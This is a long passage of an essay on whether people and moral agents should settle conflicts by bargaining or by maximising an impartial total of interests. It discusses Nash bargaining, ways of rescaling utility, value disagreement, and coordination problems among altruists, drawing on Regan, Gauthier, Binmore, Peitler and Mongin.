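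The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on the psychological theory in June 2026. Malter and Metcalfe, in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, asked people to judge the outcomes that Nash's theory recommends in two scenarios. In one scenario, over 80 per cent called the outcome immoral, and in the other, "immoral" was the most common answer. This is evidence against treating bargains as a model of moral judgement. It is weaker evidence against treating them as focal points, since people may expect and accept terms they think are immoral.

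Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, doubt that people can simulate a negotiation accurately. Research shows that negotiators overestimate how strong their arguments are, how fair their position is and how much others will agree with them. Ann and Ben might therefore each imagine a bargain that the other would reject.

Mullen and Bauman also point to evidence that people often accept results they would otherwise reject if they think the procedure was fair. An altruist could use this finding too. If Ben regards equal weight for everyone's interests as a fair procedure, he may accept a worse result from it than he would from open bargaining. But the criteria Mullen and Bauman list for a fair procedure include giving people a voice, which Ben would not have if someone just calculated the total.

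### People who cannot bargain

A bargain reflects what each side can do without the other. Collins gets 30 units instead of 50 only because she would do badly in a fight. Levine and colleagues give the example of a worker who accepts very low pay and terrible conditions because she has no better option. She is better off with the job than without it, and the Nash rule predicts terms that favour her employer. Yet many people think the arrangement is wrong.

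Someone with nothing to offer, such as an animal or a future person, does even worse. Suppose Q would make a third person, Cleo, lose 20 points, and she can neither help nor hinder Ann and Ben. A perfect altruist would count her loss, which makes the total for Q −11. Under the Nash rule, Ann and Ben would still choose Q, because Cleo isn't a party to the bargain.

One answer is that the parties may care about Cleo. Levine and colleagues allow a person's interests to include concern for others, so Cleo's loss would count if it mattered to Ann. But its weight would depend only on how much Ann cares and how much bargaining power she has.

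Levine and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain every moral judgement. They suggest that belief in universal rights may have developed from standards that people first adopted because they usually led to good agreements, and then applied to everyone. This might explain why people want to protect Cleo, but it doesn't show that Ann and Ben would gain by doing so.

Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, argue that self-interested strategy cannot explain moral judgement between unequal parties, and that contractarian theory also needs standards of fairness and justification. Mullen and Bauman similarly want a theory of morality to address whether the existing distribution of resources and power is just. But if Ann and Ben disagree about what fairness requires, they may have to bargain over that too.

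In *Altruism and normative bargaining*, Thorstad suggests that explaining altruism may require more attention to bargaining under normative conditions, those under which people ought to bargain, rather than the actual ones. For example, we could ask what the worker would accept if she had a decent alternative, or what Cleo would accept if she could speak for herself and refuse.

The difficulty is deciding how much the imagined bargainers should know. If they also don't know who they are, they are in the position of Harsanyi's observer and may choose the greatest total. The bargain then protects the weak better, but it loses its advantage over perfect altruism, because the real Ben can again object that he never agreed to it. If the bargainers keep their actual strengths, Ben has a reason to accept the result, but Cleo has no protection.

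Defenders of bargaining can point out that an altruistic procedure would not protect Cleo either unless Ann and Ben adopted it, and she cannot make them. But once they adopt it, they have to count her losses as fully as their own, whereas in a bargain they count her losses only as much as they happen to care about her.

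## Whether an impartial total is neutral

Ann and Ben could agree to count everyone's interests equally and still disagree about which plan to choose. To calculate a total, they have to decide what unit to use for each person's utility, whose interests to include, and what those interests are. Impartial people can differ on each of these choices, and any one difference can change which plan has the highest total.

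### The rate of exchange between Ann and Ben

Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by a positive number k doesn't change his preferences, but it changes the totals in the same way as weighting his points by k. As with Harsanyi's weights, P has the highest total when k is below 4/3, Q when k is between 4/3 and 6, and R when k is above 6.

If Ann and Ben could establish that a point does each of them the same amount of good, k would be 1 and an altruist would have a reason to choose P. Without such evidence, setting k = 1 only reflects how somebody happened to write down Ann's and Ben's preferences. A person who uses k = 7 and picks R can claim to be just as impartial.

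At k = 2, the total rule and the Nash rule both pick Q. Q is then worth 6 to each agent, and no agreement gives them larger equal gains, so the equal-gains rule picks it too. In 1969, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley based a solution for games on this kind of coincidence, and the economist Menahem Yaari later used it to compare theories of justice.

In every bargaining problem, the Nash agreement has the greatest total gain when units are chosen so that it gives each party a gain of 1. No agreement can have a total above 2 in these units, because adding a small chance of it to the Nash agreement would raise the product of the gains, which the Nash agreement already maximizes, so no agreement can give both parties more than 1. Conversely, if an agreement gives each party 1 and has the greatest total in some choice of units, it is the Nash agreement, because two gains that total at most 2 have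 their greatest product when both are 1. Nalebuff's *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining* illustrates the first half of this argument by rescaling the graph until the Nash agreement lies at the midpoint of a line that slopes down at 45 degrees.

Maximising total gains and equalising them therefore lead to the same agreement at exactly one rate, the one that fits the Nash bargain. In *Natural Justice* (2005), the game theorist Ken Binmore argues that societies tend to drift towards this rate. On his account, people learn from their culture how to compare one person's gains with another's. They copy standards that serve their users well, until a "fair" agreement gives people what they could have got by bargaining. Maximising an impartial total would then lead to Q, but only because the rate had adjusted to Ann's and Ben's bargaining power.

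Binmore thinks fairness can still affect the outcome when something new turns up, because people can apply the old rate before it changes. Suppose Ann and Ben are used to a rate of 2 when they discover a plan S, worth 12 to Ann and 1 to Ben in the original points. At the old rate, S totals 14 and Q totals 12, so the total rule selects S, while the equal-gains rule still selects Q. A new Nash bargain would mix S and Q, with a one-quarter chance of S and an expected 7.5 points for Ann and 2.5 for Ben. The three rules agree again only once the rate reaches 3.

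This arithmetic shows where standards would settle if they drifted, but whether they do drift that way is a question about cultural history. One vote per person gives the weak as much say as the strong, which looks like evidence against Binmore. He could reply that people won the vote once they were powerful enough to demand it.

### Putting everyone on the same scale

A fixed rule for rescaling would make the answer independent of k. The best-known rule, called relative utilitarianism, sets each person's worst option at 0 and best option at 1, then adds the values. For Ann, P is worth 1, Q 0.6 and R 0. For Ben, the values are 0, 0.75 and 1. The totals are 1 for P, 1.35 for Q and 1 for R, so the rule selects Q whatever units Ben started with.

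The economists Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, derive this scale from axioms. They start from Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no rule for combining people's rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions. They want the group's preferences to obey the axioms of expected utility, respect unanimity and ignore who holds which preferences. Arrow also wanted the group's ranking of the available options to ignore what people think of unavailable ones, and he took for granted that removing an option would not change how the group ranked the rest. No rule can satisfy all five conditions.

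Peitler and Schlag show that relaxing either of Arrow's two restrictions leaves exactly one rule. If the menu can matter, the group scales each person's utilities from 0 to 1 over the available options and adds them up. If preferences about unavailable options can matter, the group does the same over all possible options. In both cases, the relaxed restriction still applies to options that add no new extremes, meaning that each person likes them exactly as much as some lottery over the other options.

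The two scales can lead to opposite decisions. Peitler and Schlag borrow an example in which four children each get 1,001 toys under option x and 1,000 under option y, while a fifth child dies of an illness under x and recovers from it under y. If the scale covers only x and y, each child adds a full point to the option that is better for them, so x wins by 4 to 1. If the scale also includes possibilities in which each of the four children dies, one extra toy is worth almost nothing, and y wins.

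This seems a good reason to include every possible option, but Ann and Ben would then have to agree on what is possible. Suppose someone describes a plan that nobody can carry out, worth 40 to Ann and nothing to Ben. Ann's real options now cover only the bottom quarter of her scale, and the total rule picks R. If the imaginary plan were worth 20 to Ben and nothing to Ann, Ben's real options would cover less of his scale instead, and the rule would pick P. Each of them therefore has an incentive to claim that much better options exist for the other.

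Another method, which Oesterheld suggested for distant agents, gives everyone's utilities the same variance. Over the three plans, this makes a point for Ben count about 2.42 times as much as a point for Ann, so Q wins again. But variance depends on how many options of each kind are on the list. If the list contains ten versions of R and ten versions of doing nothing, differing only in their paperwork, Ben's weight falls to about 1.21 and P wins. Duplicates don't affect the 0–1 scale.

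| How Ann and Ben compare points | Weight on a point for Ben | Plan with the greatest total |
|---|---|---|
| Points as first given | 1 | P |
| Rate at which the three rules agree | 2 | Q |
| Equal variance over the three plans | 2.42 | Q |
| Equal variance with the duplicates | 1.21 | P |
| 0–1 scale over the three plans | 2.5 | Q |
| 0–1 scale with Ann's imaginary plan | 10 | R |
| 0–1 scale with Ben's imaginary plan | 0.5 | P |

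In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2024) adapts the 0–1 scale to bargaining by setting the disagreement point at 0 and each party's best option at 1. His main axiom is that a group should never prefer a lottery to every one of its possible outcomes. The Nash rule violates this axiom because it ranks a coin toss between P and R above either plan alone.

Peter Diamond points out that a coin toss gives each person a chance. Peitler argues in response that much of the toss's appeal comes from things the theory can already allow for. People may enjoy being treated alike in public, in which case a public toss is a better outcome than a secret one. A toss can also restrain a biased arbitrator or break a tie. P and R tie on the 0–1 scale, so Ann and Ben could adopt a separate rule to toss a coin in such cases.

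Peitler also cites the American Arbitration Association, which reports that its arbitrators decide clearly for one party in over 94.5 per cent of cases. That suggests people can accept a procedure as fair even when it doesn't split the difference. But most commercial disputes are about who is right under a contract, so the losing firm may have been wrong in a way that Ben, in preferring R, is not.

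Peitler uses the unscaled sum only when utilities have an absolute meaning, such as how much each person would pay for an outcome. Money gives Ann and Ben a common unit that both can observe, but a rich person will usually offer more than a poor one for the same benefit. He also describes a version with unequal weights to represent differences in bargaining power, but if the parties can choose those weights, they will argue about k again.

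### Gains and sacrifices

Even after rescaling, the parties can disagree about whether to equalise gains or sacrifices, and the choice can favour either side. Nalebuff once negotiated with a company 2,000 times the size of his own over how to split $5 million that the larger firm's buying power could save. The larger firm asked for 80 per cent, arguing that money mattered less to it, so it needed more to gain as much. Nalebuff's side replied that equal sacrifices favoured it, since a firm that cared so little about money could easily give up 80 per cent.

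The Nash rule has the same ambiguity. In Nalebuff's example, Abe and Bea share a serving of broccoli. Bea wants all of it, while Abe wants only two-thirds. If they apply Nash's axioms to what each gains compared with having no broccoli, they get half a serving each. If they apply the axioms to what each gives up compared with getting the full amount they want, Abe gets a third and Bea gets two-thirds.

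Nalebuff looks for rules that give the same answer either way. Assuming a slightly weakened version of Nash's condition about smaller sets, he shows that any such rule must pick an agreement between the one with the greatest 0–1 total and the Kalai–Smorodinsky agreement. In the broccoli example, Bea gets between one-third and three-fifths of the serving.

For Ann and Ben the range is very small. The 0–1 total picks Q, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky agreement gives P with probability 3/23 and Q otherwise, so Ann's expected utility can vary only between 6 and about 6.52. If both accept the 0–1 scale and want a rule that treats gains and sacrifices alike, they have very little left to disagree about, and P for certain is ruled out. An altruist who knows that Ann's and Ben's points are comparable will object that the 0–1 scale ignores this information.

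### Whom a common scale favours

A rule that scales everyone's utility in the same way still favours some people over others. In an example from Wei Dai, Alice and Bob each own one unit of a resource. Every unit is worth 1 to Alice. Bob's first unit is also worth 1 to him, but further units are worth only a ninth as much, and he wants no more than 1.9 units in total. Suppose the rule scales each person's utility so that their current holdings count as 0 and their best possible outcome counts as 1. Bob can gain at most 0.1, so the rule multiplies his gains by ten and leaves Alice's unchanged. An extra unit then counts for about 1.11 in Bob's hands and 1 in Alice's, so the rule moves 0.9 units from Alice to Bob.

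Peitler's version would not allow this, because it considers only agreements that leave nobody worse off than they would be without one. But the bias remains when there is something new to divide. If Alice and Bob find a third unit, Bob gets 0.9 of it and Alice gets 0.1. The scale favours people who are easily satisfied, because a little brings them all the way to 1.

The scale can also let a small difference in ownership decide who gets everything. Suppose Alice and Carol both value every unit equally, and Alice owns slightly more. Alice has slightly less to gain by taking everything, so each unit counts for slightly more when she has it. Without Peitler's restriction, she therefore gets it all, as Carol would if she owned slightly more.

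One defence is that people who don't know whom they will meet can expect to gain more from such deals than they lose, but this depends on whom they are likely to meet. If Alice is equally likely to meet Carol, who owns slightly more than she does, and Dave, who owns almost nothing, she will either lose everything or gain almost nothing. Treutlein's objection that a fixed scale can leave a party worse off than no cooperation therefore applies here too, and Alice can foresee this before she agrees to the rule.

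### Whose interests to add up

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Bedrock of Fairness* (2008), Xannon, Yancy and Zaire find a pie in a forest, and Yancy wants to split it into three equal shares. Readers asked who or what should get an equal share. One suggested that Zaire might divide himself in two, collect a quarter of the pie for each half and then merge again. Another asked why the cells in each person's body shouldn't get equal shares. Zaire might also claim a share for a dog he had with him.

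Another reply, *Giving N people each 1/Nth is nonetheless a fair sort of thing*, considers dividing the pie by body weight, so that Big Joe gets more than Tiny Anny, or by how fast each person burns food. If the pie is meant to feed people, giving them equal shares is not obviously the right way to treat them equally.

A digital mind might be able to make copies of itself. Suppose Ben is such a mind and Zaire is not, the original points are comparable, and every copy gets what Ben gets from each plan. With two Bens, the total is 10 for P, 12 for Q and 8 for R, so Q wins. With seven Bens, the totals are 10, 27 and 28, so R wins. Copying Ben has the same effect on the totals as multiplying his utilities by k, and on the 0–1 scale three Bens are already enough for R to win. But if the copies can be happy or miserable, they are more than a change of units, and an altruist has to count them even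 if Ben made them so that R would win.

The number of copies also affects the outcome of the Nash rule if each copy is a separate party to the bargain. With seven Bens, the rule gives an expected 3 to Ann and 3.5 to each Ben, which is much better for Ann than R. Bargainers have a reason to treat the copies as separate only if each could refuse a deal that the others accept.

Ann might propose weighting people by the resources they own. Ben would then gain nothing by making copies of himself, because the copies would have to share what he already owned. But if Ben owned nine-tenths of everything, a point for him would count nine times as much as a point for Ann, and the total rule would pick R again. A fixed weight for each original person avoids both problems, but it treats the copies as worth less than the person they came from.

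The 0–1 scale works especially poorly for animals and simple minds because it gives every member of the list the same distance between worst and best, no matter how much is at stake for them. Suppose Ann's dog would get slightly longer walks under P than under either of the other plans. On the dog's 0–1 scale, P scores 1 and Q scores 0. This raises P's total from 1 to 2 and leaves Q's at 1.35, so slightly longer walks decide the choice against Ben. Leaving the dog out is no more neutral, since its walks do matter to it. Ann and Ben would have to judge how much they matter, which is the kind of comparison the 0–1 scale was meant to avoid.

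### Altruists who disagree about what is good

Suppose Ann and Ben are both perfect altruists who have to choose for 100 other people. Plan X gives each person 8 units of pleasure and satisfies 5 of their preferences, while plan Y gives each 5 units of pleasure and satisfies 8. Ann thinks only pleasure is good for people, and Ben thinks only satisfying their preferences is. Both count all 100 people equally, yet Ann chooses X and Ben chooses Y.

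Such disagreements could become more common. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* is Will MacAskill's summary of an essay he wrote with Fin Moorhouse for the research organisation Forethought. They argue that much present agreement about values concerns things like health, wealth and autonomy, which are useful for almost any purpose. That agreement could disappear once technology lets people directly produce whatever they value for its own sake. Even people who agree that only pleasure matters might disagree about which experience is best.

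MacAskill doesn't expect further reflection to remove these differences. People who start with even slightly different intuitions and trust different methods of reflection may end up further apart as they reflect. If there are moral truths, the altruists might in principle discover them, but he thinks the right answers would probably seem alien. He also thinks people might resist learning them or not care enough to act on them.

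Ann and Ben could try to avoid the problem by adding up everyone's values, whatever they are. But in Yudkowsky's dialogue, when Xannon proposes combining everyone's views about the pie, Yancy objects that he already took Zaire's wishes into account when he offered him a third, and asks why Zaire should get more for being selfish.

Suppose the original points in the three-plan example measure welfare and are comparable, and that Ann is an altruist while Ben cares only about himself. Ann counts Ben's welfare as well as her own, so she values P at 10, Q at 9 and R at 4. Ben values them at 0, 3 and 4. The sums are 10, 12 and 8. P has the greatest total welfare, but Q wins because Ben's welfare is counted twice, once in his values and once in Ann's. If Ann had been as selfish as Ben, the rule would have picked P, which she prefers. Counting only welfare avoids this problem, but it leaves out concerns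 like Ben's for the distant forest.

MacAskill is more hopeful about trade between people with different values. Environmentalists who want to preserve natural ecosystems could control the Earth, while utilitarians who want to spread joy could settle distant galaxies, and each group would get most of what it wants. The two groups could make this bargain without a shared total, so they need no common unit for joy and ecosystems. He warns that such trades are harder to find when each group wants as many resources as possible, and that some groups may threaten to create things that others hate.

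The plain sum takes no account of what happens without an agreement, which is an advantage when agents can make threats. Peitler's version loses this advantage because it uses a 0–1 scale. If Ann could threaten to leave Ben at −4 unless they agree, Ben's scale would have to stretch from −4 to 4. P would then total 1.5 and Q 1.475, so the threat would move the choice from Q to P.

### Fair ways of choosing what is fair

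If the parties disagree about units, membership and value, they might look for a fair procedure to settle these questions too. But they may disagree about that procedure as well, as in Yudkowsky's dialogue about dividing a pie. Zaire says that a fair division gives him half the pie because he is hungry, while the others favour a third each. Xannon proposes to average the three opinions about fairness, which would give Zaire 14/36 and the others 11/36 each. Zaire objects that the average gives his opinion only one vote against two, when he thinks his theory is a hundred times as good as theirs. To answer him, Xannon would need a fair way to weigh opinions about fairness.

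Ann and Ben would have the same difficulty if they averaged their opinions about k. Suppose Ann says that a point for Ben is worth half a point for her, and Ben says it is worth 12. The average is 6.25, and R wins. But they could equally well ask what a point for Ann is worth in Ben's points. Ann would answer 2 and Ben would answer 1/12. Taking k as the reciprocal of the average of these answers gives 0.96, so P wins. If they multiply the two values of k and take the square root, they get about 2.45, and Q wins. All three methods treat Ann's and Ben's opinions symmetrically, but each leads to a different plan.

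Yancy wants to stop the regress at once by saying that an equal division is fair whether or not everyone accepts it, and that no procedure will satisfy every possible mind. In the comments, Yudkowsky explains that he was thinking of people who ask whom a "friendly" artificial intelligence would be friendly to, and who gets to decide. Yancy's answer is easy to apply to a pie that all three people want, but it is less useful for P, Q and R, which Ann and Ben can't divide into equal parts without first choosing units.

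A veil of ignorance does not end the disagreement either. *Disagreement behind the veil of ignorance* (Ryan Muldoon and co-authors, 2014) argues that the veil removes disputes that arise from self-interest but leaves deeper ones in place. Ann no longer knows who she is behind the veil, but she may still think that only pleasure counts, while another chooser thinks that only satisfied preferences do. Harsanyi's observer avoids this problem because he makes all the comparisons alone.

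Muldoon and his co-authors suggest treating such a dispute as a search for consensus, using models in which people revise their opinions in response to one another's. Suppose Ann starts at k = 1 and Ben at k = 7. At each step, Ann gives her own opinion a weight of 0.8 and Ben's a weight of 0.2, while Ben gives his own 0.6 and Ann's 0.4. Their opinions converge on k = 3, and they choose Q. The result is closer to Ann's starting point because she gives Ben's opinion less weight than he gives hers. Such a model can describe how people with some respect for each other come to agree, but a stubborn person has more influence on the result.

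### Rules that people settle by convention

Some philosophers conclude that no procedure needs to be uniquely fair. In *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), Gerald Gaus asks each member of a society to rank possible moral rules by their own standards. A rule is eligible only if everyone would rather live under it than have no shared rule on the matter. Several rules usually pass this test, and people can't choose between them by reasoning alone. Gaus thinks they settle on one through social life instead. As more people follow one eligible rule, others have more reason to follow it too, even if they would have preferred another.

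Peter Vanderschraaf's *Strategic Justice* (2019) defends a related view, that justice is a system of conventions from which everyone benefits. A convention is one of several arrangements that people do well to follow as long as others do, such as driving on the right. Accidents may have shaped it, and another convention might have worked as well.

The total rule could be such a convention. Over a long series of disputes in which Ann and Ben are equally likely to benefit most, both would prefer it to having no rule, and it would pass Gaus's test. For the single choice between P, Q and R, it picks P at k = 1 and fails the test, but picks Q at k = 2 and passes. A society could also settle on k by convention, perhaps by always using the 0–1 scale. Ann and Ben would then have a common measure, but they could no longer claim to have reached it through impartiality alone.

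People with no shared history can't rely on an existing convention. Distant civilisations have never interacted, and two moral communities may each arrive with their own convention. If the existing convention came from conquest, the losers may follow it only because they have no better option, and drop it as soon as they can.

### Whether a focal point has to be neutral

The altruist's best reply is that a focal point only has to stand out. Grand Central was not a neutral meeting place for two people coming from different parts of New York, and in Schelling's game with unequal prizes, most of the B's chose "heads" even though it favoured player A. If everyone expects the others to use the 0–1 scale, it can work as a focal point even though it favours people who are easily satisfied.

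This reply answers the charge that the total rule is useless because someone had to choose the units. It is weaker when the parties' interests conflict, because each then has a motive to make a different standard prominent. As Nalebuff observes about gains and sacrifices, each side will pick the perspective that favours it. Ann can appeal to the original points, and Ben to the 0–1 scale or equal variance. A standard works best as a focal point if it was well established before the parties knew whom it would help. One vote per person is such a standard in many elections.

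A party won't join an agreement that offers him nothing, even if everyone notices the standard that favours it. Suppose Ann and Ben must each name a plan without communicating, and they reach an agreement only if their answers match. Ben gains nothing by naming P, and Ann gains nothing by naming R. If each realises this about the other, both will name Q, whatever units they use.

Now suppose that P is worth 1 to Ben instead of 0, and that he expects Ann to name either P or Q. Matching on P gets him 1 and matching on Q gets him 3, so he should name P only if he is more than 75 per cent sure that she will. Schelling's B's needed to be only 60 per cent sure that the A's would say heads. About 73 per cent of the A's did, which was enough for the B's but would fall just short of what Ben needs.

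## Whether the procedure gives everyone the same instruction

Suppose Ann and Ben have settled every question about units, membership and value, and both use the perfectly altruistic procedure with the same weights. They can still fail to act together, because Ann's best action may depend on what Ben does and they may disagree about the facts.

### Doing what is best given what others do

In a game called Hi-Lo, Ann and Ben each choose High or Low without communicating. Each gets 10 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if they choose differently.

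Selfish players and altruists want the same outcome here, since both choosing High is best for each player and has the greatest total. But the instruction "do what is best given what the other does" only requires Ann and Ben to match each other's choice. If both choose Low, both have followed it correctly, because either would lower the total from 2 to 0 by switching alone.

Most people find Hi-Lo easy. Ann should choose Low only if she is more than 10/11 sure that Ben will, and she probably isn't. But it is hard to say what reason she has to expect him to choose High. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, imagines two footballers who must simultaneously go left or right. They have a 10 per cent chance of a goal if both go left, 11 per cent if both go right, and none otherwise. Their coach tells them both to go right. One player objects that going right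 is good for him only if his teammate also goes right, and that the coach has given his teammate no better reason to do so than he has given him. The player is asking what he should do given what he expects his teammate to do, and the coach has only answered the question "What should we do?"

The mistake is more tempting when the worse outcome isn't so bad. In an example from Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), Whiff and Poof each have a button. The world is worth 10 units if both push, 6 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. Both are act utilitarians, so each does whatever has the best consequences given the circumstances, including what other people do. If neither pushes, both have done what their theory requires, but the world is 4 units worse than it could have been. Whiff should leave his button alone if he is more than 62.5 per cent sure that Poof will do the same.

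The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that rational people of goodwill who knew all this about each other would aim for the best outcome. Regan agrees that Whiff and Poof should both push, but denies that act utilitarianism requires them to. If Poof doesn't push, the theory requires Whiff not to push either, however reasonable it was to expect Poof to push.

### Whether altruists could rely on promises

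Talking might not solve Ann and Ben's problem. In *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967), the philosopher David Hodgson argued that promises would be useless among people who all knew one another to be consistent act utilitarians.

Suppose Ann promises to choose High. She will keep her promise only if doing so has the best consequences, and having promised affects that only if it has led Ben to expect High and choose it himself. Ben knows this, so the promise gives him a reason to expect High only if he thinks Ann believes that he expects it. Ann can believe that only if she thinks he has such a reason. Each belief depends on the other, so the promise gives neither of them a new reason to choose High. Hodgson made a similar argument about telling the truth, which usually does good only if the listener expects to be told the truth.

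The philosopher David Lewis replied that people can use precedent. If they have kept promises in the past, Ben has a reason to expect Ann to keep this one, and then keeping it does have the best consequences. Piper answers in *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider* that this begs the question. A precedent has to begin with people behaving in a regular way, and Hodgson argues that people who followed only the principle of utility would never have had a reason to begin. That objection is serious for a whole society that has never followed any other principle. It matters less to two firms or governments that adopt the altruistic procedure today, because the people around them already keep promises.

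Regan found a weakness in Hodgson's related argument about punishment. Suppose everyone knows that a ruler punishes only when punishing does the most good, that punishment does good only by deterring later crimes, and that there will be exactly ten chances to offend. Punishing the tenth offence would deter nobody, so the ruler won't do it. Since everyone knows that, punishing the ninth offence can't make anyone fear punishment for the tenth, so the ruler won't punish the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier offence, back to the first.

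Regan points out that this assumes nothing the ruler does will change people's expectations. If they see him punish the first offence and start to worry about the second, the punishment may have done the most good after all. If nothing could change their minds, punishment would be pointless, and a theory would not be wrong to forbid it. Promises could gain force similarly, if Ben begins to rely on Ann after seeing her keep her word a few times. But that requires repeated dealings, and many bargains happen only once.

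### Choosing as a group

Another reply is to add a principle for choosing between equilibria, which are combinations of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. Gauthier (1975), in *Coordination*, proposed that if one equilibrium is better for somebody than any other equilibrium and no worse for anybody, each person should play their part in it. In Hi-Lo, that means choosing High. Gauthier thought this principle completed act utilitarianism without departing from its spirit, since people who follow it still care only about the consequences of their acts.

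Sugden is not persuaded. The principle is an instruction to the players as a group, and Ann gets the best consequences by following it only if she can expect Ben to follow it too. A rule book could include this advice for both of them, but they would still need a reason to treat the book as authoritative, and he thinks Gauthier doesn't give one.

Sugden seems right that Gauthier's principle doesn't follow from act utilitarianism, but it can still serve as a focal point if each party expects the others to use it. It suits perfect altruists especially well. They all judge an outcome by the same total, so they all rank the outcome with the greatest total first, and none of them can improve on it by changing their own choice. The principle therefore always gives them an instruction, unless outcomes tie for the greatest total. But they reach that outcome only because they already expect one another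 to aim for it, and the proposal to use it as a focal point was supposed to establish that expectation.

When two outcomes are equally good, the agents need some further cue to choose the same one. Gauthier's example is a traveller from Leicester to London in 1910 who has told a friend that her train arrives at five past twelve. Two trains arrive at that time, at different stations, and neither person minds which they use. One company, the Midland, carries more passengers, so its station stands out. Gauthier suggests that they treat the choice as one between looking for what stands out and ignoring it, rather than one between stations. If meeting is worth 5 to each, each gets 5 if both look for what stands out, but expects only 2.5 if either picks a station at random. Following his principle, both then go to the Midland station.

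Sometimes people in identical positions have to do different things. In another of Regan's examples, the world is worth 4 if exactly one of Whiff and Poof pushes, 3 if both do, and nothing if neither does. If they reason in the same way, the best they can do is each push with probability 0.8, which gives an expected value of 3.2. To be sure of getting 4, they need a cue that treats them differently, such as alphabetical order. Superrationality, in which each player treats his own choice as evidence about the other's, doesn't provide such a cue.

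Regan shows that altruists can fail to act as a group if each counts his share of what the group achieves. Suppose sixty people out of a hundred are needed to produce a benefit of 50 units, and anyone who doesn't take part can produce 1 unit alone. Fifty-nine are already taking part. If Jones joined, his share of the credit would be a sixtieth of 50, or about 0.83 units. That is less than the 1 unit he can produce alone, so he stays out and the group loses the 50-unit benefit.

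Regan proves that no theory that prescribes only acts can guarantee that its followers, however many there are, will achieve the best outcome they could together. His own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, therefore prescribes a two-step decision procedure. Each person first identifies the others who are willing and able to cooperate, then does his part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone else will behave. In Hi-Lo, Ann chooses High if Ben is also a cooperator. If he isn't, and she knows that he will choose Low, she chooses Low too.

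This theory comes closer than act utilitarianism to the procedure that bargaining parties need, because it tells them all to carry out one plan. But they must also agree on who belongs to the group. Ann can count Ben as a cooperator only if he will do his part, and he will do it only if he counts her as one. Jonathan Harrison had dismissed a similar idea as circular or self-contradictory, and Regan spends two difficult chapters arguing that the theory is neither. Even if it is logically sound, Ann may misjudge Ben's willingness to cooperate and choose High alone.

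### When altruism creates the problem

In Hi-Lo, selfish players face the same difficulty as altruists. But the economist Kenneth Corts used a simple model in *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006) to show that altruism can create coordination problems that selfish people don't have. We can see how by dividing the totals in Regan's first example between Whiff and Poof, with Whiff's payoff listed first.

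| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 5, 5 | 4, −4 |
| **Whiff doesn't push** | −4, 4 | 3, 3 |

A selfish Whiff pushes his button whatever he expects Poof to do, since he gets 5 rather than −4 if Poof pushes and 4 rather than 3 if Poof doesn't. Poof reasons the same way, so both push and reach the highest total, 10, without having to guess what the other will do. Two perfect altruists consider only the total, so whether each should push depends on what he expects the other to do. If each expects the other not to push, neither pushes, and the total is 6.

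Corts also showed that people who care about others, but less than about themselves, can produce a lower total than selfish people even when there is no coordination problem. Blackorby and colleagues found that when only one of two parties decides, giving more weight to the other can't lower the total. But it can when both decide, because one may take advantage of the other's kindness. Suppose Ann decides whether to help Ben with his share of a joint project, and Ben decides whether to work hard. Ann's payoff is listed first.

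| | Ben works hard | Ben takes it easy |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann doesn't help** | 10, 10 | 4, 4 |
| **Ann helps** | 9, 13 | 2, 17 |

If both are selfish, Ann doesn't help and Ben works hard, for a total payoff of 20. If each instead gives the other's payoff half the weight of their own, Ann helps whatever Ben does. Once she helps, Ben values working hard at 17.5 and taking it easy at 18, so he takes it easy and the total falls to 19. If both were perfect altruists, Ann would help, Ben would work hard, and the total would be 22.

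This matters for parties who hope to approach the greatest total by each gradually becoming more generous. In this example, going halfway gives them a smaller total than no generosity at all, and Ann, who drops from 10 to 2, has good reason to turn back.

### When the parties disagree about the facts

Suppose Ann and Ben are perfect altruists who also want to coordinate, and they are organising a concert. An outdoor concert would be worth 10 to each of them in dry weather and 2 in rain. An indoor concert would be worth 6 to each in any weather. Ann thinks the chance of rain is 90 per cent, so she expects 2.8 each from the outdoor concert and chooses indoors. Ben thinks it is 10 per cent, so he expects 9.2 each and chooses outdoors. They disagree only about the chance of rain, but if Ann sends the musicians to the hall and Ben sends the audience to the park, there will be no concert.

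They could average their estimates, but that isn't always sensible. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Say one ball in ten is white. Ann and Ben each draw a ball in private and put it back, and both draw white. Someone asks each of them how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them. Each thinks the other probably drew black, so each answers 10 per cent, and the average is also 10 per cent. But anyone who hears both answers can work out that both balls were white, and that the number is therefore certainly even, because a person who had drawn black would have answered 90 per cent.

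If Ann and Ben hear each other's answers, they will work this out too. Mongin cites a theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann that people who start with the same beliefs can't keep disagreeing once their current estimates are common knowledge. Altruists who can talk should therefore compare estimates before they add anything up. That won't help if they started with different beliefs, and agents who can't communicate can't compare estimates.

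### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Disagreement about facts can also make people agree when perhaps they shouldn't. Suppose Ann and Ben now each value their own plan at 1 and the other's at 0. They could draw lots, which gives each an expected value of 0.5. Or they could agree to carry out Ann's plan if it rains and Ben's if it doesn't. If Ann is 90 per cent sure it will rain and Ben is 90 per cent sure it won't, each expects 0.9 from this agreement and prefers it to drawing lots.

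Economists call such agreement spurious unanimity, a term Mongin coined. Ann and Ben prefer the same arrangement for contradictory reasons, since rain can't be both likely and unlikely. If the true chance of rain is r, Ann can expect r and Ben 1 − r, which add up to 1, the same as from drawing lots. Their own expectations add up to 1.8 only because they use different forecasts.

*Philippe Mongin*, an obituary, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. Mongin's own example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich neighbour. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect it to sweep away the old way of life. Others love the old way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to add a little convenience without threatening that way of life. Mongin argues that an outside body deciding whether to fund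 the bridge should give their unanimity no weight, though it has no reason to oppose the bridge either.

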